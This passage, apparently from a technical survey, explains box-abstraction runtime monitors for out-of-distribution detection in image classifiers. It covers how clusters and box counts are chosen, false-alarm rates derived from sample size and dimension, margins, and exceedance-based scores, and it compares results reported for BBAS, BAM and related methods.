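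*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Neural Activation Prior* (2024) provides independent support for including the maximum. It reports that an ID image is much more likely than an OOD image to produce a few very strong responses within a channel. Many networks apply global pooling before the penultimate layer, which reduces each channel to a single value and discards the distribution of values within it. Most detectors use only what comes after this step.

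Detectors also bounded summaries of channels before BBAS. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (2019) describes a detector that stores each class's lowest and highest training values for correlations between channels at several layers. *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (2021) treats this detector as summing deviations from a minimum and a maximum for each channel. Replacing the correlations with each channel's maximum made the detector marginally better on average, although each version was clearly better in some cases.

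### What normalisation discards

Dividing a vector by its length removes its overall size but keeps the proportions between its entries. If every value in the two-channel example were ten times smaller, the normalised minima and maxima would be the same, and so would the fractions, which depend only on signs. The BBAS summaries therefore hardly change when all the responses in a layer weaken or strengthen by the same factor.

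The evidence conflicts on whether normalising feature vectors, which discards their length, loses useful information. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that vector length varies much more than the Mahalanobis method assumes, and that the method systematically accepted OOD images with short vectors. It could detect these images after normalisation. Yet *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) uses length as the detection score. In ResNet-18, length separated ID from OOD images quite well in the penultimate block of layers, and better than in the last block.

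The two findings are compatible because length can distort a distance that combines it with other information and still be useful when measured separately. A box could include length as one more coordinate, but BBAS does not. Yahiaoui and colleagues cite earlier work on nearest-neighbour detection to support normalising, but their ablation study, which changed one design choice at a time, includes no run without normalisation.

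Normalisation also makes each coordinate depend on every channel. Suppose the maximum of the second channel in the example rises from 1.5 to 15. The normalised maxima change from (0.8, 0.6) to about (0.13, 0.99), so the first coordinate may now fall below its lower bound even though the first channel has not changed. One unusual channel can therefore cause several violations, which makes it harder to trace a warning to its source.

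### How many layers to include

In the BBAS ablation, Yahiaoui and colleagues started with the penultimate layer of ResNet-18 and added summaries of progressively earlier convolutional layers. They used the exceedance count as the detection score. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

| Layers bounded | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD | CIFAR-100, near-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
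| Penultimate only | 92.52 | 90.04 | 83.48 | 79.62 |
| With last convolutional layer | 92.94 | 90.25 | 84.74 | 77.73 |
| With last two (default) | 94.47 | 90.67 | 88.03 | 77.45 |
| With last three | 95.24 | 90.75 | 90.01 | 77.05 |
| With last four | 95.45 | 90.68 | 89.91 | 76.21 |

Yahiaoui and colleagues describe their default layers in two ways. In the ablation, they define them as the last two convolutional layers of each residual block, the unit from which a ResNet is built. In the main comparison, they mention only the last two convolutional layers, so anyone who wants to reproduce the default has to resolve this ambiguity first.

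On CIFAR-100, moving from the penultimate layer to the default raised the far-OOD result by 4.55 points and lowered the near-OOD result by 2.17. On CIFAR-10, the same change raised the far-OOD result by 1.95 points and the near-OOD result by 0.63. The near-OOD gain is not much more than the uncertainty of roughly 0.4 points that the paper reports for each of the two near-OOD figures.

The far-OOD images have different edges and colours from the training photographs, so many of these images violate bounds in the earlier layers. The near-OOD images contain mostly the same kinds of patches as the training photographs, so bounds on those patches provide little information about whether the object is new.

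Uninformative coordinates can obscure the difference between ID and OOD images, because the exceedance count gives every coordinate the same weight. Suppose a near-OOD image violates three more late-layer bounds than a typical ID image. The designer then adds 1,000 earlier coordinates, each of which has an independent 1% chance of falling outside its bounds for either image. Both counts rise by about 10, give or take 3, so the random variation is as large as the original difference. This example is simplified, since real coordinates are not independent. CIFAR-100 also has fewer training images per class, so its bounds are computed from fewer values, which may explain why its near-OOD results suffered more.

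Yahiaoui and colleagues chose two layers as a compromise, using the same OOD data sets on which they compared BBAS with other detectors. This would normally favour their method, but the effect is probably small here, since three layers would have given better far-OOD results on both data sets. For the larger ImageNet tests, they used only the last convolutional layer and the penultimate one.

### Which summaries to include

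A second part of the ablation compared the kinds of values in the boxes, again by AUROC in percent:

| Values bounded | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD | CIFAR-100, near-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penultimate activations | 92.52 | 90.04 | 83.48 | 79.62 |
| Channel minimum | 94.27 | 90.54 | 86.44 | 77.92 |
| Channel maximum | 93.29 | 89.72 | 87.50 | 75.83 |
| Activation fraction | 95.83 | 90.15 | 87.18 | 72.06 |
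| All combined (default) | 94.47 | 90.67 | 88.03 | 77.45 |

Yahiaoui and colleagues conclude that the combination is consistently the most robust. It has the highest average over the four columns but is best in only two. The activation fraction alone did better on CIFAR-10 far-OOD images, and the penultimate activations alone did better on CIFAR-100 near-OOD images. The fraction is risky to use by itself because it was 7.56 points behind the penultimate activations on those CIFAR-100 images.

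The channel minimum did surprisingly well, averaging only about 0.4 points below the combination and never falling more than 1.7 points behind the best result in a column. After ReLU, the minimum would be zero for any channel that is inactive at even one position, so its performance is evidence that the values before ReLU contain useful information that the network discards.

### Vision transformers

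Vision transformers divide an image into patches, represent each patch by a vector and pass the vectors through a stack of encoder blocks instead of a series of convolutional layers. Yahiaoui and colleagues tested two, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, and bounded the output of the last encoder block, which they also used for clustering. They did not report boxes on earlier blocks. Meza De la Jara and colleagues found that adding earlier layers made little difference to vision transformers trained on labelled images, so a monitor for this kind of model may lose little by using only the last block.

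## Choosing how many boxes to use

The number of boxes per class determines how closely the accepted region follows the training data. A single box per class has to span the gaps between separate groups of vectors, so it can enclose a lot of empty space. A monitor with one box per training input rejects almost every new input.

A single tight box around the five vectors from the first section has an area of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The two boxes around the upper-left and lower-right groups have a combined area of 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09, an eighth as much. Five boxes, one per vector, have zero area.

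Splitting a cluster can only shrink the accepted region, because part of a set of vectors cannot have a wider range than the whole set. Each split may therefore cause more false alarms but reduce the number of missed novelties. With k-means this is only a tendency, since adding a centre may regroup all the points instead of splitting one cluster. Wu and colleagues studied this choice in their 2021 paper on resolution boxes and describe the effect of very small clusters as a form of overfitting.

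### Stopping when the clusters stop improving

The stopping rule of Henzinger and colleagues uses the sum of squared distances between the points and their cluster centres, called the inertia. If $I_k$ is the inertia with $k$ clusters, the program stops at the first $k$ for which

$$1 - \frac{I_{k+1}}{I_k} < \tau.$$

A large threshold τ gives a few large boxes, and a small one gives many small boxes. For the five vectors, the best clustering at each $k$ has these values:

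| Clusters | Inertia | Improvement from one more cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.072 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.218 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.110 | 77% |
| 4 | 0.025 | 100% |
| 5 | 0 | – |

With τ = 0.6, the program stops at two clusters, because a third would reduce the inertia by only 50%. With τ = 0.4, it continues until every vector has its own box.

Henzinger and colleagues used τ = 0.07 for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the coarser value of 0.3 for the traffic signs.

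The rule is related to the elbow method, in which an analyst plots the inertia against $k$ and looks for a bend in the curve. Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, argues that this method lacks theoretical support. Some of his objections do not apply to the threshold τ. It depends on a ratio, so rescaling the data does not change the result, and it can yield a single cluster. But Schubert also objects that inertia falls as $k$ grows even if the data contain no clusters, and τ does not correct for that.

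For evenly spread points in $d$ dimensions, Schubert cites the expectation that inertia declines in proportion to $k^{-2/d}$. Adding one cluster then reduces the inertia by a fraction $1 - (k/(k+1))^{2/d}$. With τ = 0.07, the program would divide such data into 14 clusters in two dimensions, three in ten dimensions and one in 40, even though the data has no real clusters. The same τ is therefore stricter in some layers than in others. A designer cannot easily correct for this, because activations probably vary in fewer directions than the layer has neurons, and the number of those directions is unknown.

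Schubert recommends older alternatives, such as the variance ratio criterion. For $n$ points, it selects the $k$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{(I_1 - I_k)/(k-1)}{I_k/(n-k)},$$

which compares the spread between clusters with the spread within them. In his test with 25 partly overlapping clusters, elbow-type rules suggested anything from 3 to 38. The variance ratio criterion found 25, as did a corrected version of the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises each additional cluster. The variance ratio has its own weakness. It cannot choose a single cluster, and on evenly spread data it chose many unless the user also checked whether the winning score was convincing.

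The number of clusters in the data may also be the wrong number of boxes. If one cluster stretches along a diagonal, a single box around it is mostly empty, and several boxes fit it better. A rule that correctly finds one cluster, and so uses one box, would then make the accepted region too large.

### Setting the number from the size of the class

Two later monitors derive the number of boxes from the number of training vectors. The object-detection monitor BAM comes from Wu, He and colleagues (2024), in *BAM*, which has the same first author as the 2021 paper. An object detector locates several objects in an image and classifies each one, and BAM compares 1,024 activations per object with the boxes. For a class with $m$ vectors, the designer chooses a target of ρ vectors per cluster, and k-means forms

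$$k = \lfloor m/\rho \rfloor$$

clusters. The target is only an average, because k-means does not make clusters of equal size. A cap of 10,000 clusters protects the running time, but $k$ never exceeded 8,000 in the experiments. With 7,000 boxes for cars, processing an image with 1,000 candidate regions took 94.4 milliseconds, compared with 85.4 without the monitor.

Varying ρ from 100 to 300 had little effect on BAM's FPR95. BAM enlarges its boxes after clustering until they accept 95% of the in-distribution vectors, which probably offsets much of the difference between small and large clusters. The number of boxes may still matter for methods without this step.

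BBAS sets the number of boxes for each class to the square root of the class size, rounded down. Yahiaoui and colleagues chose this rule, together with their clustering algorithm, to make the clusters as spherical as possible without creating many of them. They do not derive the rule from an error rate. The table compares it with BAM's rule at ρ = 100.

| Vectors in class | BAM: boxes | BAM: vectors per box | BBAS: boxes | BBAS: vectors per box |
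|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 100 | 22 | 23 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 100 | 70 | 71 |
| 50,000 | 500 | 100 | 223 | 224 |

With more data, BAM's rule adds boxes but keeps the average number of vectors per box the same, while the square-root rule increases both. For small classes, such as those in CIFAR-100 with 500 training images each, the square-root rule makes very small clusters, whose boxes are more likely to reject new in-distribution inputs.

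Neither formula accounts for how the vectors are arranged. A compact class and a scattered one get the same number of boxes if they have the same number of vectors. With the threshold τ, the number of boxes does depend on the arrangement, but the designer has to find a suitable value for τ.

### Clustering coverage

To help choose the number of boxes, Wu and colleagues introduced clustering coverage in 2021. It measures how much space several small boxes occupy within the single tight box around the same vectors. For $m$ vectors, they divide the single box's range in each coordinate into $m$ equal intervals, leaving out any coordinate that never varies. This gives $m^d$ cells, where $d$ is the number of remaining coordinates. They call the divided box a box with a resolution. The clustering coverage is the share of its cells that the small boxes occupy.

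The five vectors give a 5 × 5 grid over [0.1, 1.0] × [0.2, 1.0], with cells 0.18 wide and 0.16 high. The box [0.1, 0.2] × [0.5, 1.0] lies within the first column (0.1 to 0.28) and extends from the second row (0.36 to 0.52) to the fifth, so it covers four cells. The box [0.6, 1.0] × [0.2, 0.3] lies within the first row (0.2 to 0.36) and extends from the third column (0.46 to 0.64) to the fifth, so it covers three cells. The clustering coverage is therefore 7/25 = 0.28.

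The same count works for any box. Suppose that in one coordinate the single box runs from $a$ to $b$ and a small box from $a'$ to $b'$. The small box occupies

$$\left\lceil \frac{m(b'-a)}{b-a} \right\rceil - \left\lfloor \frac{m(a'-a)}{b-a} \right\rfloor$$

intervals, or one interval if $a' = b'$. Multiplying these numbers over all coordinates gives the number of cells. For the first small box, the horizontal count is $\lceil 0.56 \rceil - \lfloor 0 \rfloor = 1$ and the vertical count is $\lceil 5 \rceil - \lfloor 1.875 \rfloor = 4$.

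The two small boxes fill 12.5% of the single box's area, but the coverage is 28% because a partly filled cell counts in full. The difference shrinks as more vectors make the grid finer.

Small boxes can overlap, and an exact count of the cells in their union is too expensive in many dimensions. A set of 6,000 vectors with 40 coordinates has a grid of about $10^{151}$ cells. Wu and colleagues therefore estimate the coverage from the individual boxes and their pairwise intersections:

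$$r_u = \sum_i \mathrm{cov}(B_i), \qquad r_l = r_u - \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{cov}(B_i \cap B_j).$$

Here $\mathrm{cov}$ is the coverage of a single box. The upper bound $r_u$ counts a cell once for every box that covers it. Subtracting the pairwise intersections gives $r_l$, which counts a cell inside two boxes once but a cell inside three boxes 3 − 3 = 0 times, so $r_l$ is a lower bound.

The lower bound is not guaranteed to hold, because two boxes can occupy different parts of the same cell without intersecting, and both formulas then count that cell twice. In the five-vector example, the boxes share no cell, so both bounds equal 0.28. In the MNIST experiments, the bounds differed by less than 0.1%.

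### Searching for a useful range of τ

Clustering coverage lets a designer narrow down τ using the training vectors, without any OOD examples. Wu and colleagues found that coverage hardly changes when τ is near 0 or 1. They use a binary search to find the two values of τ where these flat parts end.

To find the upper point, $\tau_{\max}$, the program starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and computes the coverage at the midpoint, 0.5. If this is lower than the coverage at τ = 1 by more than a chosen tolerance, the program continues with the upper half, and otherwise with the lower half. After five halvings, the interval is about 0.03 wide. A similar search from the other end gives $\tau_{\min}$, and the designer then tunes τ between the two.

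This works only if differences in coverage are large enough to detect, and in many dimensions they may not be. A box that spans half of the range in each of 40 coordinates covers $0.5^{40}$, or about $10^{-12}$, of the single box's volume. A box that spans 90% of each range covers only 1.5%. In a layer of 40 neurons, the first few splits could bring the coverage close to zero. Any further change would be smaller than an ordinary tolerance, so the search would treat the remaining values of τ as equivalent even if they produced quite different boxes.

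The published coverage plots are all for the output layer, which has ten neurons. In that layer, a box that spans half of each neuron's range has about 0.1% of the single box's volume, so the problem is milder but already present. The plots do not show whether the search gives useful values for wider hidden layers. Low coverage also does not guarantee that the small boxes fit the data closely, since most of the space inside each may still be empty.

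### Boxes for misclassified inputs

The inputs that Henzinger and colleagues discard supply another guide to the number of boxes. For each class, Wu and colleagues build a second set of boxes around the vectors of training inputs that the network wrongly assigned to that class. Their monitor then gives one of three verdicts:

- **Accept** if the vector lies in a box for correct classifications and in none for misclassifications.
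- **Uncertain** if it lies in a box of each kind.
- **Reject** if it lies in no box for correct classifications, whether or not it lies in one for misclassifications.

In the toy network from the first section, the verdict depends on the clustering. The box around the two misclassified vectors is [0.289, 0.389] × [0.281, 0.381]. With a single box around the four correctly classified vectors, [0.078, 0.79] × [0.062, 0.71], a new input at (0.3, 0.3) lies in both boxes and gets the verdict "uncertain". If two boxes replace the large one, the input lies in neither of them, and the monitor rejects it. The monitor would also reject an input at (0.58, 0.56), which it accepts when it uses the large box.

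A monitor can return many uncertain verdicts because its boxes are too large or because the network produces similar activations for correct and incorrect classifications. Wu and colleagues suggest lowering τ to tell which. If the uncertain verdicts disappear while the monitor still accepts familiar inputs, the boxes were too large. If they disappear only because the monitor also rejects many familiar inputs, either boxes are a poor shape for these features or the network does not separate correct from incorrect classifications.

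The absence of uncertain verdicts is weak evidence that a monitor is good because, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, such verdicts also disappear if every cluster contains a single vector. An accurate network also makes few errors, which leaves little data for building the second set of boxes. The network in their MNIST experiment classified 99.76% of the 60,000 training images correctly, leaving about 144 errors, or roughly 14 per class.

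### Twelve thresholds on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

To measure the effect of τ, Wu and colleagues tried twelve values from 1.0 down to 0.01. They built a separate monitor for each value, each digit and each of the network's last four layers, 480 in total. The test set combined 10,000 MNIST images with 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images of clothing, which the monitors were supposed to reject. Building all the monitors took 2,473 seconds. The slow part was searching for the number of clusters. Trying the values of τ in descending order saved time because each search could start from the number of clusters found for the previous value.

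For the monitors on the output layer, Wu and colleagues report the following:

- The number of familiar images that the monitor accepted fell only at very small values of τ, in most cases below 0.1.
- False alarms were rare, but missed novelties were very common at large values of τ. Smaller values greatly reduced them.
- The number of uncertain verdicts was usually zero or fell to zero at a small τ.
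- The digits differed in their sensitivity. For 3, 5, 6 and 9, performance did not depend on τ.

Over most of the scale, a designer could shrink the boxes and detect more clothing with almost no increase in false alarms. The trade-off became noticeable only near the lower end, which includes the value of 0.07 from the 2019 experiment. However, this was an easy comparison because clothing looks nothing like digits.

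Wu and colleagues conclude that each class and layer should have its own threshold, τ. Combining different values of τ for different digits gave a higher F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) than using one value for all of them. However, using the same value everywhere is one of the possible combinations, so the best combination cannot score lower on the images used to choose it. A fair test would need novel images of a different kind from those used to choose the thresholds.

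When Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 were the familiar data, large values of τ again produced many uncertain verdicts, which small values could remove.

### The choice of clustering algorithm

Two algorithms can divide the same vectors into the same number of clusters and still produce very different boxes. Wu and colleagues used k-means but left open which algorithm is best. K-means may be a poor choice because it minimises the sum of squared distances to the centres rather than the size of the boxes. A single stray point in a cluster of 1,000 hardly changes that sum but can stretch the box considerably.

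BBAS uses hierarchical clustering, which starts with every point in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until the chosen number remains. The linkage rule defines the distance between two clusters. Single linkage uses the distance between their closest points, complete linkage uses the distance between their farthest points, and average linkage uses the mean distance over all pairs of points with one from each cluster.

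For example, take four points on a diagonal, (0, 0), (1, 1), (2.1, 2.1) and (3.3, 3.3), and divide them into two clusters. Single linkage joins neighbours in a chain, so it puts the first three points in one cluster and leaves the last alone. The boxes have a combined area of 2.1² = 4.41. Complete linkage pairs the first two points and the last two, for a combined area of 1² + 1.2² = 2.44. Complete linkage avoids long clusters, which tend to leave a lot of empty space in their boxes.

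In the BBAS ablation, Yahiaoui and colleagues compared all three linkage rules with k-means while varying the number of clusters per class. They measured AUROC with the exceedance count as the score:

- With single linkage, the results hardly changed as the number of clusters grew. Yahiaoui and colleagues attribute this to its elongated clusters, because further splits barely reduce the total volume of the boxes.
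- With complete linkage, more clusters improved both near-OOD and far-OOD detection on CIFAR-10 but slightly reduced near-OOD detection on CIFAR-100.
- Average linkage typically fell between the two.
- K-means did worse than complete linkage.

Yahiaoui and colleagues attribute the weak performance of k-means to the high dimension of the features. The difference in distance measures may also contribute. BBAS clusters images by their activation fractions, which it compares using Manhattan distance (the sum of the absolute differences), whereas k-means uses squared Euclidean distance.

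The results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 probably differ because of the amount of data per box. With 22 clusters per class, each box is built from about 227 of the 5,000 training images in a CIFAR-10 class, but only about 23 of the 500 in a CIFAR-100 class. The lowest and highest of 23 values depend heavily on which images are in the sample. Like uninformative coordinates, this noise can hide the small difference between near-OOD and familiar images.

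AUROC also does not fully reflect the drawbacks of small boxes. If smaller boxes raise every image's exceedance count by the same amount, the ranking of the images and the AUROC stay the same, but a monitor that rejects any vector outside the boxes would issue many more false alarms. The modest effects in the ablation therefore do not show that small clusters would affect such a yes-or-no monitor just as little.

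The ablation also varied the features that determine the clusters, while keeping the features in the boxes fixed. The table gives the AUROC in percent:

| Clustering feature | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD | CIFAR-100, near-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel minimum | 94.25 | 90.63 | 87.88 | 78.15 |
| Channel maximum | 94.27 | 90.50 | 87.47 | 77.94 |
| Penultimate activations | 94.07 | 90.64 | 86.68 | 78.82 |
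| Activation fraction (default) | 94.47 | 90.67 | 88.03 | 77.45 |

On CIFAR-10, the features differ by at most 0.4 points. On CIFAR-100, the activation fraction was best for far-OOD images and worst for near-OOD images, while the penultimate activations showed the opposite pattern. Since no feature was clearly better overall, a designer can reasonably choose one that takes little compute to cluster.

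Complete linkage needs a lot of computation for large classes because it compares pairs of points. According to Schubert, the standard algorithm for hierarchical clustering takes time proportional to the cube of the number of points, while each k-means iteration takes time proportional to the number of points multiplied by the number of clusters. On CIFAR-100, BBAS clustered one small class at a time and took 14 seconds in total, less than the 46 seconds it took to run the training images through the network. But a class with 700,000 vectors, which would give 7,000 boxes at BAM's ρ = 100, has about 245 billion pairs.

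## Setting the boundary and the rate of false alarms

A tight box ends at the most extreme values in its sample, so ordinary new inputs can fall just outside it and raise false alarms. The false alarm rate depends mainly on the number of feature vectors in the sample and the number of coordinates. A designer can estimate the rate from these two numbers before testing, then lower it by widening the boxes or by replacing the yes-or-no check with a threshold on a score.

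### How often a tight box rejects familiar inputs

Suppose that $m$ training values of one coordinate and one new value are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each of the $m+1$ values is equally likely to be the largest, so the new value is the largest with probability $1/(m+1)$. It is the smallest with the same probability. It therefore leaves the observed range with probability

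$$\frac{2}{m+1}.$$

The shape of the distribution does not matter. With $d$ coordinates, the expected number of exceedances is the sum of these probabilities, $2d/(m+1)$, even if the coordinates depend on one another, because expectations add. The probability of at least one exceedance is at most the expected number, so a single tight box rejects a new in-distribution input with probability at most $2d/(m+1)$.

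If the coordinates are independent, the acceptance rate is exactly

$$\left(\frac{m-1}{m+1}\right)^{d}.$$

The penultimate layer of ResNet-18 has 512 neurons. A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, which the square-root rule of BBAS divides into clusters of about 71. The two cases give very different results:

| Vectors in the box | Expected exceedance count | Acceptance rate with independent coordinates |
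|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| 71 | 14.2 | 5 in 10 million |

For 512 coordinates, a box needs 20,479 vectors before the limit $2d/(m+1)$ falls to 5%.

### Correlation, zeros and multiple boxes

Real activations are correlated, which leaves the expected number of exceedances per input unchanged but concentrates them in fewer inputs. Suppose the 512 coordinates form 16 independent groups of 32, and the coordinates within a group always rise and fall together. For a box built from 71 vectors, the average count is still 14.2, but the acceptance rate is $(70/72)^{16}$, or 64%. The other 36% of inputs have at least 32 exceedances each. If all 512 coordinates moved together, the box would reject only 2.8% of new inputs.

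ReLU breaks the assumption of a continuous distribution, because many activations are exactly zero. If a neuron was zero for any training input in the box, its lower bound is zero and no new value can fall below it. For neurons that are often zero, the expected number of exceedances is therefore about half as large, or 7.1 with 71 vectors. Under independence, this raises the acceptance rate only to about 8 in 10,000. A neuron that was zero for every training input in the box has the range [0, 0], so any positive activation counts as an exceedance.

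A class with 70 boxes accepts an input if any box contains it. The extra boxes would hardly help if each were built from a random share of the 5,000 vectors. With independent coordinates, the chance that any of the 70 accepts a new input would be at most 4 in 100,000. Boxes built from clusters of similar vectors do better, because a new vector usually resembles one cluster more than the others. But the vectors in a cluster are not random draws from the class, so the formula is only a rough guide. BBAS clusters images by their activation fractions, and its boxes may behave more like boxes built from random groups in features unrelated to those fractions.

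The formula also assumes that the feature vectors of new inputs come from the same distribution as those used to build the box. This is doubtful if the box was built from the network's training images. The CIFAR-10 networks of Henzinger and colleagues classified 99% of their training images correctly but only 71% to 95% of the test images, depending on the number of classes. Activations for new images are therefore probably more scattered, which would increase false alarms. A designer can avoid this by building the boxes from labelled images that the network has not trained on.

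### Tolerance regions and convergence

Statisticians studied the same problem long before neural networks, using tolerance regions, which contain at least a stated share of a population with a stated confidence. In 1942, Samuel Wilks published a lemma that requires no knowledge of the underlying distribution. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) uses this lemma to certify that at least a given share of a region of inputs produces a chosen output.

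In one dimension, the range of $m$ values contains at least a share $R$ of the population with probability

$$1 - mR^{m-1} + (m-1)R^{m}.$$

With 93 values, this probability reaches 95% for $R = 0.95$.

A similar argument works for a box. We make one cut for each of its $2d$ faces, each time through the outermost remaining point in that direction, and discard the region beyond it. The sample of $m$ points divides the space into $m+1$ pieces with equal expected probability, and the cuts remove $2d$ of them. The remaining region lies inside the tight box. For 512 coordinates and 5,000 vectors, this gives 95% confidence that the tight box contains at least 78% of the class, however the coordinates are correlated. With fewer than 1,024 vectors, the argument gives no guarantee.

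Henzinger and colleagues proved that false alarms cannot occur under convergence, but the same arithmetic applies to that condition. For a continuous distribution, a new value lies outside the range of $m$ samples with probability $2/(m+1)$, which decreases as $m$ grows but never reaches zero.

Each time the sample doubles, each bound moves about 0.69 times (ln 2) on average. A box with 512 coordinates has 1,024 bounds, so they move about 710 times in total, whether the sample grows from 1,000 to 2,000 or from one million to two million. The moves may become very small, and a lower bound of zero after ReLU cannot move at all. A long period without changes does not prove that the bounds have converged. If 1,000 new inputs all fall inside the box, the designer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rejection rate is below about 0.3%.

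### Widening the box

The simplest margin is a constant δ that the designer subtracts from every lower bound and adds to every upper bound. Cheng and colleagues describe it as a small, tunable buffer. Neurons' activations differ in scale, so the same δ can be negligible for one neuron and very large for another.

A relative margin avoids this by enlarging each interval in proportion to its length. For an interval with centre $c_i$ and half-width $r_i$, a margin of γ gives

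$$[\,c_i - (1+\gamma)r_i,\; c_i + (1+\gamma)r_i\,].$$

In the two-class example network, the box for class A has the range [0.45, 0.51] in the second coordinate, so its half-width is 0.03. The almost familiar input has a value of 0.516 in that coordinate. A constant margin of 0.006 would admit it, but a relative margin would have to be 20% of the half-width because the interval is narrow. The plainly unusual vector (0.2, 0.24) would need a relative margin of 700%.

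Henzinger and colleagues tested relative margins on MNIST with five known and five unknown digits. A factor of 0.09 removed all false alarms while keeping detection as high as possible. Their definition divides a point's distance from the centre by the border's distance from the centre. This ratio is above 1 for any point outside, so 0.09 presumably means an enlargement of 9%.

They chose this factor using the results for the test images, so it was guaranteed to produce no false alarms on those images. The test set contained about 5,000 images of known digits, so a new image from the same source still has only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of needing a larger margin than all of them. They did not report how many false alarms the 10% enlargement removed for the traffic signs.

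The margin needed depends on the sample size and on how quickly extreme values become rare, so about 10% is not a general rule. Suppose that each of 512 activations follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. A new value then exceeds the highest of $m$ training values by more than δ with probability $e^{-\delta}/(m+1)$. For a new vector to have an expected 0.05 activations above their upper bounds, a box around 5,000 vectors needs δ = 0.72, or 8% of the average maximum. A box around 71 vectors needs δ = 4.96, slightly more than the average maximum, and a 10% margin would lower the expected number for that box only from 7.1 to 4.4.

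### Trimming the bounds and tolerating violations

A designer can also set the bounds at quantiles, such as the 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles, instead of the lowest and highest values. This makes the bounds less sensitive to a few extreme inputs but increases the number of exceedances. If 1% of values fall outside each range, an ordinary input has about five exceedances across 512 coordinates. The monitor therefore needs a rule that tolerates some exceedances, and it is no longer guaranteed to accept every training input.

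Cheng and colleagues describe a monitor by Hashemi and others that bounds each neuron's activation by its mean plus or minus κ standard deviations and issues a warning only if the number of violations exceeds a limit, such as two. If activations were Gaussian, about 0.3% of values would lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, which gives about 1.5 violations per input across 512 neurons.

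Cheng and colleagues call the Gaussian assumption arbitrary and recommend Chebyshev's inequality instead. For any distribution with a finite variance, at most $1/\kappa^2$ of the values lie more than κ standard deviations from the mean. For κ = 3, this is 11%, or up to 57 violations per input on average. To guarantee a rejection rate below 5% without tolerating any violations, the bounds would have to lie 101 standard deviations from the mean. The inequality is safe, but when used this way in many dimensions, it gives bounds too loose for a useful monitor.

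### Bounds that absorb small input changes

A margin in feature space does not correspond directly to a change in the image. In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, Chih-Hong Cheng instead derives the margin from changes to the input. He ran a monitor on a laboratory race track, where a network computed waypoints from camera images. Slight variations, such as changes in daylight, caused too many false alarms, and enlarging the monitor with validation data did not solve the problem. He gives 1% as an example of an unacceptable false alarm rate for automated driving.

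One method considers every version of a training input whose values differ from the original by at most Δ. For each monitored neuron, it computes lower and upper bounds guaranteed to contain the activations for all these versions. The box then covers the ranges between these bounds instead of only the training activations. The variation can also be applied to the values at an intermediate layer instead of the input.

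In the two-class example, the second hidden neuron computes $0.3x_1 + 0.6x_2$, so if each input value can change by up to 0.01, the result can change by up to 0.009. The upper bound of 0.51 therefore rises to 0.519, and the box admits the nearby input (0.5, 0.61), whose value is 0.516.

Cheng proves that if the monitor issues a warning, no training input lies within Δ of the new input in every coordinate of the chosen layer. With separate boxes for each class, the guarantee would apply only to training inputs for which the network predicts the same class as for the new input. The guarantee does little to rule out warnings caused by ordinary variety within a class. Two photographs of different cats can differ greatly in almost every pixel, so a small Δ around one does not cover the other.

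On the race track, the method reduced false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125%. Cheng says the detection rate for darkness, a construction site and ice on the track stayed roughly the same, but he gives no figures for it and calls the evaluation preliminary. He also found that some monitors with no false alarms raised only a few warnings.

Cheng's implementation computes the bounds by passing intervals through the network layer by layer. This ignores the relations between neurons and can greatly overestimate the possible activations in a deep network. The guarantee still holds, but the box may become so large that many novel inputs fall inside it and are missed. Applying the change at a later layer shortens the calculation, but Δ then no longer describes a change to the image.

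### Scores instead of a fixed border

The exceedance count and distance let a designer choose a border after building the boxes. For a feature vector $v$ and the set $\mathcal{B}_k$ of boxes for class $k$, Yahiaoui and colleagues define them as

$$\mathrm{EC}(v,k) = \min_{B\in\mathcal{B}_k} \sum_i \mathbf{1}\!\left(v_i \notin [l_i^B, u_i^B]\right),$$

$$\mathrm{ED}(v,k) = \min_{B\in\mathcal{B}_k} \sum_i \max\!\left(l_i^B - v_i,\; 0,\; v_i - u_i^B\right).$$

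The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A monitor rejects an input if its score exceeds a threshold. This makes small boxes more practical, because the threshold can allow for the exceedances that ordinary inputs have.

Counting the coordinates that fall outside the box gives a violation of 0.001 the same weight as a violation of 10. The distance to the box reflects the size of each violation, but it gives more weight to coordinates with a larger scale. In BBAS, an activation fraction can be anywhere from 0 to 1, while a typical entry of a 512-coordinate vector with length 1 is about 0.04. A large change in one fraction can therefore outweigh violations in many of the vector's coordinates.

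BAM, the object-detection monitor by Wu and colleagues, uses the same distance to enlarge its boxes. It expands them to include the in-distribution vectors that fall outside, nearest first, until the boxes accept 95% of the in-distribution vectors. Wu and colleagues do not say which data they use for this step. They cannot have used only the vectors the boxes were built from, because tight boxes already accept all of those. If they used the in-distribution test data, the monitor would accept 95% of it by construction.

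Enlarging a box to include a vector moves only the faces that the vector lies beyond, while a distance threshold admits vectors beyond every face. For example, the vector (0.3, 0.9) is at a distance of 0.1 from the box [0.1, 0.2] × [0.5, 1.0]. Including it widens the first interval to [0.1, 0.3] and leaves the second unchanged. A threshold of 0.1 would also admit that vector, along with vectors up to 0.1 beyond any other face.

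BBAS can weight the scores by the predicted class probabilities, which changes what a score of zero means. Yahiaoui and colleagues interpret the weighted score as the expected anomaly when the true class is uncertain. Softmax gives every class a positive probability, so the weighted score is zero only if the vector lies inside a box of every class. For example, if an image lies inside a box of its predicted class, which has a probability of 0.9, but has a count of 200 for another class with a probability of 0.1, its weighted score is 20. The threshold must therefore also be set using weighted scores.

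### Calibrating on held-out inputs

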